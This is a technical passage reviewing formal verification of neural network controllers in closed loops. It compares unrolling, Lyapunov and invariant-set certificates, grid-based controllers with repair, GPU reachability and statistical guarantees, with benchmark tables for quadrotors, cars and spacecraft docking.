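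From the listed layers, we calculate that the convolutional controller has about 8,400 hidden neurons and 219,000 parameters. Adding the generator brings the total to about 55,000 neurons for one control step and 165,000 for three unrolled steps, 17 times as many as in the 50 quadrotor controllers. The closed-loop competition's ceiling of a thousand neurons therefore doesn't apply to closed-loop proofs in general. However, these proofs cover generated images and a plant with only two state variables.

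Because the plant is linear, α,β-CROWN could handle it as an extra layer. Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 cells and looked for cells from which the car is sure to stop in time. With the convolutional controller acting 20 times a second, the one-step method proved none of the cells safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. Each cell is 0.6 metres wide, and a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step. But a car at the edge of a cell can cross into the next one, so the method marks the whole next cell as reachable. This repeats at every step, so the computed car moves forward 0.6 metres at a time until it crashes.

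Unrolling helped because it made the rounding less frequent. Cai and colleagues also tried slower controllers, which have the same effect. The table lists their results for the convolutional controller in order of the time between roundings.

| Time between roundings | Steps unrolled and control rate | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 at 20 per second | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 2 at 20 per second | 384 |
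| 0.1 s | 1 at 10 per second | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 3 at 20 per second | 2,669 |
| 0.2 s | 2 at 10 per second | 2,892 |
| 0.2 s | 1 at 5 per second | 2,859 |
| 0.3 s | 3 at 10 per second | 5,739 |
| 0.4 s | 2 at 5 per second | 5,883 |
| 0.6 s | 3 at 5 per second | 6,035 |

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Two copies of the network at 20 steps per second yielded no more proofs than one copy at 10. Slowing the controller made it only slightly less safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells at 20 steps per second and from 3,617 at five. With three steps unrolled, the share of cells that neither simulation nor proof could settle fell from 38.7 percent at the fastest rate to 3.5 percent at the slowest.

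The transformer version gave nearly the same result as the convolutional one at 10 steps per second, with 5,707 cells proved safe after unrolling three steps. Attention made the proofs slow but didn't prevent them. The transformer took 3,609 hours of computing time in total, compared with 374 for the convolutional version.

### Where unrolling stopped

Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for the aircraft and three for the car. On the aircraft, the second step multiplied the computing time by 77. If a third step did the same, the analysis would take about 35 years on one machine. Exact analysis is especially prone to this growth in computing time because nnenum may have to divide each case from the first step into many more in the second.

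The time rose more slowly for the car, where α,β-CROWN only had to compute bounds. Going from one step to three roughly tripled the time for the convolutional version and added 37 percent for the transformer. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine times from machines with different processors. Cai and colleagues still found going further impractical, because the network and the analysis time kept growing.

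The latent variables add inputs with every unrolled step, which doesn't happen with an ordinary controller. The surroundings can change between images, so each step needs its own set of latent variables. The car's network has six inputs for one step and 14 for three, and it would have 202 for 50. Splitting the input region is practical when a network has few inputs, and unrolling removes that advantage.

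For the car, unrolling more steps would also help little at the slowest control rate, where only 348 cells remained undecided. The grid is a more serious limit, because the tool must analyse the unrolled network separately for each cell. Each test has only two state variables, and Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially as variables are added.

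## Replacing many steps by a condition on one step

An unrolled network grows with every control step, so unrolling alone can't prove that a system stays safe forever. Some methods instead prove a condition on a single step. If the condition holds throughout a region and no step takes the system out of that region, then the condition holds at every later step once the system starts there.

These methods also test how much of the gap comes from errors that compound over time. A one-step proof does not pass a computed set to a next step, so errors cannot compound. If compounding were the main obstacle, one-step methods should handle much larger controllers, but the controllers in the published examples below are mostly even smaller than those verified over many steps.

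### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, where the system should come to rest, and positive everywhere else. The condition on one step is

V(f(x, N(x))) < V(x)

for every state x in a region, except at the equilibrium or in a small target set around it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step. After k steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value.

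For a one-dimensional example, take the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + x(k)² + u(k) with the controller u = −1.5x, which gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + x(k)². Let V(x) = |x|. Then

V(next state) = |0.5 + x|·|x|

If x is between −0.4 and 0.4, the factor |0.5 + x| is at most 0.9, so V falls by at least 10 percent. The next state is therefore also in this range, and the same argument applies to it. From 0.4 the state moves to 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and after 50 steps it must be within 0.0021 of zero. The condition can fail further from zero. From 0.6 the state moves to 0.66 and 0.77 and keeps growing.

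The cart from the discussion of wrapping shows how much this approach can help. Its controller is u = −p − v, and the true states shrink while boxes around them grow. Let V = p² + pv + v². Substituting the cart's equations gives V(next state) = 0.91·V exactly, for every state. If p and v both start between −1 and 1, V starts at 3 or less. After 50 steps V is at most 0.027, which puts the position within ±0.19. The true range is ±0.18, and drawing a new box at every step gave ±23.5.

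### Forward-invariant sets

A safety proof doesn't need the system to approach an equilibrium. It only needs a set C that the system cannot leave:

if x is in C, then f(x, N(x)) is in C

A set with this property is forward-invariant. If C contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is always safe. Both C and V are certificates, objects whose one-step properties imply a fact about all later steps.

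C usually has to be smaller than the set of safe states. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. If the brakes can decelerate the car at up to *a* m/s², C can only include states in which the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the car's speed.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for unlimited time also rely on an invariant set. They found it by following the aircraft step by step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. With a certificate, someone proposes the set in advance and the verifier only checks it.

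The choice of certificate limits what the proof can show. For the cart, the states with V ≤ 3 form an invariant set that extends to positions of ±2, although the cart never gets past about 1.32. We can use this set to prove that the cart never reaches 2.5, but not that it never reaches 1.5.

### One network for the whole condition

An open-loop verifier can check a one-step condition if the controller, plant and certificate form a single network:

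1. The controller computes the control value from the state.
2. The plant's equations compute the next state from the state and the control value.
3. Two copies of the certificate compute V for the current state and the next one.
4. A final layer computes (1 − κ)·V(current) − V(next).

The verifier then has to prove that the output is at least a fixed threshold, zero, for every state in the region. Bound propagation through the combined network keeps track of how the control depends on the state.

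Ladner and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB could not express properties that apply the same network several times, so the benchmark proposers had to build everything into one network. The 2026 version allows several networks in a query.

The proof must also cover the states where V is below some level ρ, but most verifiers take a box as input. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then used the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues instead have the verifier check that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases enough and the next state is still in the box.

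In the paper's example, two state variables each follow x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) with u = −x, and V is the squared distance from the origin. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 moves straight towards the centre. The new condition certifies the whole square, but the earlier methods certify only the largest circle that fits inside it, which covers 79 percent of the area. By the same calculation, with six variables the earlier methods certify only 8 percent of the corresponding volume.

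### Whether larger networks become verifiable

The open-loop competition has two benchmarks of this kind. One, LSNC-ReLU, involves a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a neural controller and a Lyapunov function V. Its network had 275 parameters and six inputs in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues list results only for α,β-CROWN, which solved all 80 queries. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values, so solving all 80 does not necessarily prove stability for the whole region.

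The other benchmark, cersyve, checks invariant sets for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query covers the entire bounded state space. The network has two outputs, one for whether the set excludes unsafe states and one for whether it is invariant. In 2025 these networks had about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, far fewer than VGGNet16 in the same competition. The tools' results differed on 12 queries that year.

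Research papers report similar sizes. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers with eight neurons in each hidden layer and verified them with α,β-CROWN. The table shows some of their results. The certified share, which we calculate from the reported volumes, is the fraction of the searched box from which the proof guarantees convergence.

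| System | State variables | Certified share | Subproblems | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 79% | 14,196 | 2.2 s |
| Path tracking, limited steering | 2 | 39% | 78,144 | 3.6 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 8% | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 52% | 134,187 | 5.3 s |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | 0.9% | 41 million | 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.0% | 154 million | 49 s |
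| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h |

In the two systems with limited sensors, the controller does not receive the full state, so a second network, called an observer, estimates it. The errors in this estimate count as extra state variables. The quadrotor with lidar therefore has four physical variables and four errors.

Network size does not explain the differences in difficulty. In the earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues, verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum and 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor, 120 times as long, even though the quadrotor used less neural network. The pendulum had a controller with four layers of eight neurons and a neural Lyapunov function with another 40 neurons, while the quadrotor had a controller with two layers of eight neurons and a quadratic Lyapunov function. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables and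 a more complicated plant.

The planar quadrotor's controller has 146 parameters, and the quadrotor controller in the closed-loop competition has about 64 times as many. So removing the time steps has not led to larger controllers in these examples. The examples don't prove that larger controllers can't be verified this way, because all the controllers in both papers are tiny. Testing a large controller on a two-variable plant would separate the effect of network size from that of the plant's dimension.

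Removing the time steps seems to help with long horizons. The competition's CartPole remains unsolved, while the Lyapunov proof for a cart and pole took 2.7 seconds to compute and holds for all time. The comparison is loose, because the plants have different equations and Shi and colleagues trained their controller specifically to make this proof possible.

### Large regions of states

A one-step condition has to hold throughout a large region of states. For the pendulum, the region includes angles and angular velocities from −12 to 12. The bounds over the whole region are very loose at first, so α,β-CROWN splits it into smaller boxes. The number of boxes can again grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

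The certified share in the table also tends to fall as variables are added. For the quadrotor with lidar, the verifier had to search a box about 900 times as large as the region it certified. States outside that region are easier to check, since the verifier only has to show that V is at least ρ there, but it still has to cover them with boxes.

### No margin at the equilibrium

V is zero at the equilibrium and stays zero after a step from there, so the condition holds at that point with no margin. Close to the equilibrium the margin is tiny, so even a small error in the bounds can exceed it.

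Suppose x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) and V(x) = |x|. If a verifier bounds V separately before and after the step, then for states from a to b, with a positive, V is at least a before the step and at most 0.5b after it. The proof works only if b is at most 2a. The verifier can cover 0.5 to 1, then 0.25 to 0.5, and so on, but it never reaches zero. Ten ranges on each side of zero bring it to within 0.001 of zero.

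Suppose n variables all halve at each step, and let V be the largest absolute value among them. Covering the region between one value of V and half that value then takes 4ⁿ − 2ⁿ cubes, which is 12 for two variables, 4,032 for six and 65,280 for eight. Differently shaped pieces might reduce these numbers.

Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve the relation between the two values of V. For positive x, the decrease is exactly 0.5x, so a single query can cover the whole range from 0 to 1. But a range that extends to both sides of zero includes the corner of |x|, which makes the bounds loose again. Yang and colleagues therefore changed α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the equilibrium.

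They also built some of the required properties into the networks, so these properties need no proof. They subtracted the controller's output at the equilibrium and added the correct control value, so the controller outputs exactly that value there. The formula for V guarantees that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

Another solution is to leave out a small target set around the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the system reaches this set, and a separate argument must show that it stays close.

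### The plant inside the network

The combined network contains the plant's equations, which may include sines, cosines and products. Splitting never makes these functions exactly linear, so a nonlinear plant can require many more subproblems. Yang and colleagues also had to extend α,β-CROWN to handle all the operations in their systems.

LSNC-ReLU avoids this by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Cersyve does something similar for a robot dog. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced that benchmark, describes fitting one network to the robot and its controller together. Sidrane and colleagues' objection to approximated plants applies to both.

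The systems in the table also move in discrete time steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds. The formula for each step approximates the continuous motion, and the proofs cover neither the approximation error nor the states between steps. Closed-loop tools such as CORA have to enclose the whole continuous path, so part of the speed of the one-step proofs comes from an easier plant model.

### Finding a certificate

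The one-step condition can fail even when the controller is good. For the cart, suppose V is the larger of |p| and |v|. At p = v = 1, the next position is 1.1, so V increases even though the cart is stable. The level sets of this V are boxes, and the condition fails for the same reason that boxes grow in a step-by-step analysis.

Someone therefore has to find a certificate that works. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a common approach. A learner trains a candidate on sampled states, and a verifier either proves it correct or returns a counterexample. The learner adds any counterexample to its samples and retrains the candidate.

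Yang and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together. They searched for counterexamples with fast gradient-based attacks and ran the full verifier only after training. This made training quick, but it did not directly encourage networks with tight bounds. For the quadrotor with lidar, training took 7.5 minutes and verification took 8.9 hours.

Shi and colleagues used certified training instead. Their method, CT-BaB, works as follows:

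1. Divide the region into boxes.
2. Compute a guaranteed upper bound on how badly the condition could fail in each box.
3. Train the controller and the certificate to lower these bounds.
4. Halve each box that still has no proof, and repeat.

For the planar quadrotor with full state information, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, the bounds alone proved the condition in 95.6 percent of them. α,β-CROWN then started from these boxes and finished the proof in 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the earlier controller. The certified region was also 16 times as large.

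Much of the work had moved into training, which took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time was slightly longer than before. For the quadrotor with lidar, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8, and the certified region was 164 times as large. Reusing the boxes was essential there, because α,β-CROWN did not finish within 12 hours when it started from the undivided region.

### Discarding the parts already proved

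Most of the remaining work is in the subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces their number using information that bound propagation already produces.

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1, and CROWN shows that the output is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This doesn't prove that the output is never negative over the whole square, but it does prove it wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5. An ordinary verifier would halve the square and start again on both halves. Clip-and-Verify keeps only the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is below 0.5, and can use it in two ways:

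- **Relaxed clipping** encloses the triangle in a smaller box, here from 0 to 0.5 in each variable. This leaves a quarter of the original area.
- **Complete clipping** uses the inequality itself to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the smaller box limits it to 1, while the inequality limits it to 0.5.

On an older version of the Lyapunov benchmark, α,β-CROWN verified 40 properties with 142,293,985 subproblems. Complete clipping verified the same properties with 5,334,421, a reduction of 96 percent. The time fell by only 27 percent, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer.

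The gain was greater on harder problems. For one planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For a version with a larger certified region, only complete clipping succeeded, and it took 29 hours.

These methods make each proof more efficient, but Yang et al. and Shi et al. both still describe the number of state variables as a limitation. Shi et al. suggest that splitting neurons as well as inputs during training might help with larger systems.

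## Methods that admit larger controllers, and what they give up

Most of the proofs so far had to bound every neuron in the controller over a whole set of states at every control step. To reduce or avoid this work, a developer can keep the large network out of the proof, train a controller whose neurons need no bounds, run the analysis on graphics processors, or settle for a statistical guarantee. Some of these methods allow networks with millions of parameters and others allow proofs over hundreds of steps, but each gives up something that an ordinary closed-loop proof provides.

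### A large planner with a small tracking controller

Robot software often has two layers. A planner chooses a path, and a tracking controller keeps the robot close to it. Many recent planners are generative models, which learn from example trajectories and can propose several paths for the same task, sometimes from an image or a written instruction. These planners often have millions of parameters.

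Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, leave the planner out of the proof. Their method, SaGe-MP, builds a library of verified paths:

1. Ask the planner for a path, and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Treat the path as a fixed list of numbers.
3. Join all the control steps of the robot following this path into one network, and bound the robot's states with CROWN.
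4. Add the path to the library if the bounds show that the robot avoids every obstacle and reaches the goal from every state in a small starting box.

When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

The tracking controller takes as input the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path. It only has to correct small errors, so it can be tiny. Two hidden layers of eight neurons were enough for a quadcopter with 12 state variables following a path from a diffusion model, a common type of generative model. The proof covers 100 steps of 0.05 seconds and took 2,153 seconds, with the starting box cut into four pieces. With the same hidden layers, steps and number of pieces, a proof for a simpler quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, took 123 seconds on average, so the larger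 plant accounts for most of the 17-fold increase.

This analysis joins 100 steps, five times as many as the longest of the earlier unrolling examples, the running robot. The method probably works here because the starting box is small and the controller keeps pulling the states back to the path. When Nath and colleagues used a single path for a large starting set, the computed set grew out of bounds.

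The guarantee holds for every starting state in the box and every disturbance up to a fixed size, but only at the control steps of a discrete-time model. Of 126 paths from the diffusion planner, 78.5 percent were safe when the planar quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4 percent when the tracking controller followed them. By using only verified paths, Nath and colleagues could guarantee safety from the whole starting box.

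In return, the planner has much less choice of paths, because the robot can follow only those verified in advance. A larger library reduces this loss. Suppose a fraction p of the planner's paths are close enough to the one it now proposes, and that all of these can be verified. A library of ln(1/α)/p random paths then contains at least one of them with probability at least 1 − α. If p and α are both 0.05, the library needs 60 paths, and verifying them one after another at 2,153 seconds each would take about a day and a half.

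New obstacles are less of a problem, because the reachable sets don't depend on where the obstacles are. In one test, checking the stored sets against a new layout took 0.12 seconds.

### Controllers that act on a grid of cells

Bak and Tran verified collision avoidance by rounding the state to a grid before it reached the network, and suggested that a real system could include the rounding. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) builds the rounding into the network before training. An extra first layer replaces the state with the bounds of the grid cell that contains it. The network then outputs the same control value for every state in a cell, and training adapts the network to this restriction.

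Their tool, BBReach, never has to bound a neuron. Each control step goes as follows:

1. Cut the reachable set along the cell boundaries.
2. Run the network once for each cell to find its control value.
3. Follow each piece through the plant's equations with that value held constant.
4. Merge neighbouring pieces to keep their number down.

The network can have any size and any type of layer, because the tool only runs it. With a grid controller, the error in the network's output is also zero, so only the plant's error remains. With an ordinary controller, the output error can be large. When Tian and colleagues applied POLAR to one for a plant with two state variables, the error interval for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

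The resulting control is coarser. For the earlier plant, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), the control could be u = −1.5c, where c is the centre of the cell that contains x. With ten equal cells between −1 and 1, every state from 0.8 to 1 gets the control value −1.35, so the next state lies between 0.25 and 0.65. Over all ten cells, the next state lies between −0.65 and 0.65. The range then shrinks to ±0.45, ±0.35 and ±0.25, and stays there. These ranges are exact, but the original controller would bring the state to zero. Cells a tenth as wide would bring it to within 0.025 of zero, but with n state variables that takes 10ⁿ times as many cells.

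The method also can't verify an existing network. The developer has to train a new controller with the grid in place.

### Repairing a grid controller

A grid also makes a controller easier to repair, because changing the control value in one cell doesn't affect the others. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called ReachECO. It follows the reachable set until some piece might become unsafe, then looks for a different control value that keeps that piece safe. If there is none, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, ReachECO goes back one step at a time until it finds a change that leaves a safe option at every later step. A constraint solver combines the required changes, and the analysis resumes from the earliest step they affect.

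The controllers consist of lookup tables instead of neurons. Each table reads six bits and outputs one, and gradient-based training sets its contents. The first stage compares every state variable with a list of thresholds, which divides the state space into cells.

The most striking result is that ReachECO proved three controllers safe for spacecraft docking, which no tool in the closed-loop competition has solved for the full starting set. Kresse and colleagues used the competition's plant and speed limit, but trained new controllers with two layers of 1,024 tables each. They also made the task harder by using starting positions that cover almost twice the competition's area and by requiring the spacecraft to obey the speed limit all the way to the dock, which took the analysis over 850 control steps instead of 40.

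| Controller | Simulated runs safe before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

With 161 thresholds for each of the four state variables, the grid has about 689 million cells, so even the third controller needed changes in only a tiny share of them. The restriction to cells did little harm to performance, since all three repaired controllers scored within 4 percent of the competition's tanh controller on the training reward.

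For a simplified cruise control task with two state variables, Kresse and colleagues obtained proofs that hold for unlimited time, because the reachable set eventually stopped growing. Before repair, 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs ended in a collision, depending on the controller. Repair and proof together took an average of 2 seconds when ReachECO started with a formula for the states from which braking can still prevent a collision, and 19 seconds without the formula, when ReachECO tried only full braking as a repair.

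### Parallel and differentiable reachability

Other researchers keep ordinary neural controllers and try to make the analysis much faster. Shen and Chou's DiffReach, which combines CROWN with Taylor models, stores every set in an array of the same shape, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the computed volume by 70 percent and raised the time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

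DiffReach is also differentiable, which means that it can compute how a small change in each of the controller's weights would change the size of the reachable sets. Training can therefore reduce those sets directly. Shen and Chou minimise

tracking error + λ·log(1 + V)

where V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all steps and λ sets how much their size matters. Starting with long horizons made training unstable, so they begin with one step and gradually add more. The resulting controllers had much smaller computed sets than ordinary ones and tracked their targets almost as well. This resembles the robust training in the competition's navigation benchmark, but here the penalty applies to the whole closed loop.

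The controllers are still small. Those for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For the block-pushing robot, the guarantee covers only a neural network model of the plant.

Errors still grew over time despite the faster analysis. Shen and Chou compared the volume of the quadrotor's computed sets with an estimate from simulated runs. Such an estimate can only err on the low side. The computed volume was typically 1.9 times the estimate at the original horizon. With a horizon five times as long, it was 18.6 times the estimate, excluding the 42 percent of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the three angles that describe the quadrotor's orientation reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24 percent.

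DiffReach had less difficulty with the plant alone. For six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total, it took 0.2 seconds to bound the states over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The position ranges it computed were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs.

### Statistical guarantees from simulated runs

A statistical method simulates the loop many times from random starting states. If each run has a chance p of failing, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent when p is greater than about 3/n. So if 1,000 runs are all safe, we can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of runs would fail. To show that fewer than one in a million would fail, we need about three million safe runs.

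A statistical method can handle networks that no closed-loop verifier could analyse, because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the size of the controller or the number of state variables. A larger network only makes each run slower, roughly in proportion to the computation needed for one pass through the network.

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for reachable sets. For instance, we could simulate 999 runs, record each run's greatest distance from a planned path, and take the 990th smallest of these distances. A new run then has at least a 99 percent chance of staying within that distance of the path.

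This holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the simulated ones. More precisely, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Nath and colleagues point out that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this assumption. A variant called adaptive conformal prediction relaxes it, but guarantees only that predictions are right often enough on average over a long period.

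The docking controllers' safety depends heavily on the starting conditions. The competition's tanh controller was safe in every simulated run from the starting region that Kresse and colleagues used. But when they started 1,000 runs from a circle 130 metres around the dock, most of which lies outside that region, 4.8 percent were unsafe. A statistical guarantee for the first set of starting states would not apply to the second. An ordinary proof is also limited to its starting set, but it covers every state in that set, however unlikely.

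Simulation can also miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated a planar quadcopter a million times and found seven collisions. A test with 100,000 runs would have had about an even chance of finding none. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so a single analysis was enough to flag a possible collision, which the simulations confirmed.

Sometimes neither simulation nor reachability analysis can settle whether a controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues trained a grid controller to steer a car around two obstacles. It was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. This could have been a rare failure that the runs missed or an error in the bounds. Without needing to determine which, ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells and proved the new controller safe in 42 seconds.

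### Whether controller size was the limit

Nath and colleagues compared tracking controllers of different sizes. The larger ones imitated the expert data more closely and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger. When they analysed a neural planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons in the same way, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together. Increasing controller size therefore does loosen the bounds, at least for CROWN without branch and bound.

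Some researchers put the practical limit for verifying a neural network inside a control loop at a few hundred neurons. This is too strict as a general rule, since POLAR handled quadrotor controllers with up to 1,000 neurons when the starting set was small. The limit depends on the tool and the starting set as well as the network.

The docking result suggests that the controller was the main obstacle in that benchmark. CORA's reachable set exploded within 40 steps. A grid controller allowed a proof over more than 850 steps with the same plant and speed limit, from a larger starting set. Repair doesn't explain the difference, because the second controller needed none. But the grid cuts the reachable set into very small pieces. The starting velocities alone span roughly 90 cells in each direction, or about 8,100 combinations. A conventional verifier might also have succeeded with pieces this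 small, although it would have had to bound all 512 neurons for each piece at every step.

A comparison on the cruise control task gives some idea of how much time that bounding takes. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers by repeatedly retraining and checking them until the proof succeeded. Repair took an average of 25 seconds for lookup-table controllers and 1,760 seconds for ReLU networks with four layers of 64 neurons, which they checked with the tool by Teuber and colleagues. The two kinds of controller started with different faults, so only part of the 70-fold difference comes from the verifiers.

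Once the size of the controller no longer matters, the number of state variables becomes the main limit. ReachECO's test systems have only two to four, and Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional plants the most important challenge for future work. If the starting set of the competition's quadrotor spanned ten cells in each of its six varying dimensions, the analysis would begin with a million cells.

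Many state variables are manageable when the starting set is small. Fang and colleagues use linear feedback instead of a neural controller and start from a single known state with bounded disturbances. Their method produced guaranteed bounds for 14 coupled quadrotors with 168 state variables over 25 steps, and for a planar quadrotor with six state variables over 7,500 steps. The bounds did not grow uncontrollably over the longer horizon, because the method chooses the feedback partly to keep them small.

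None of the other methods with formal guarantees combined a wide range of starting states with many state variables either, even when the controller was tiny or had no neurons. Nath and colleagues handled 12 state variables and Shen and Chou handled 72, but both used small ranges of starting states. Kresse and colleagues covered a wide range, but with only four state variables.
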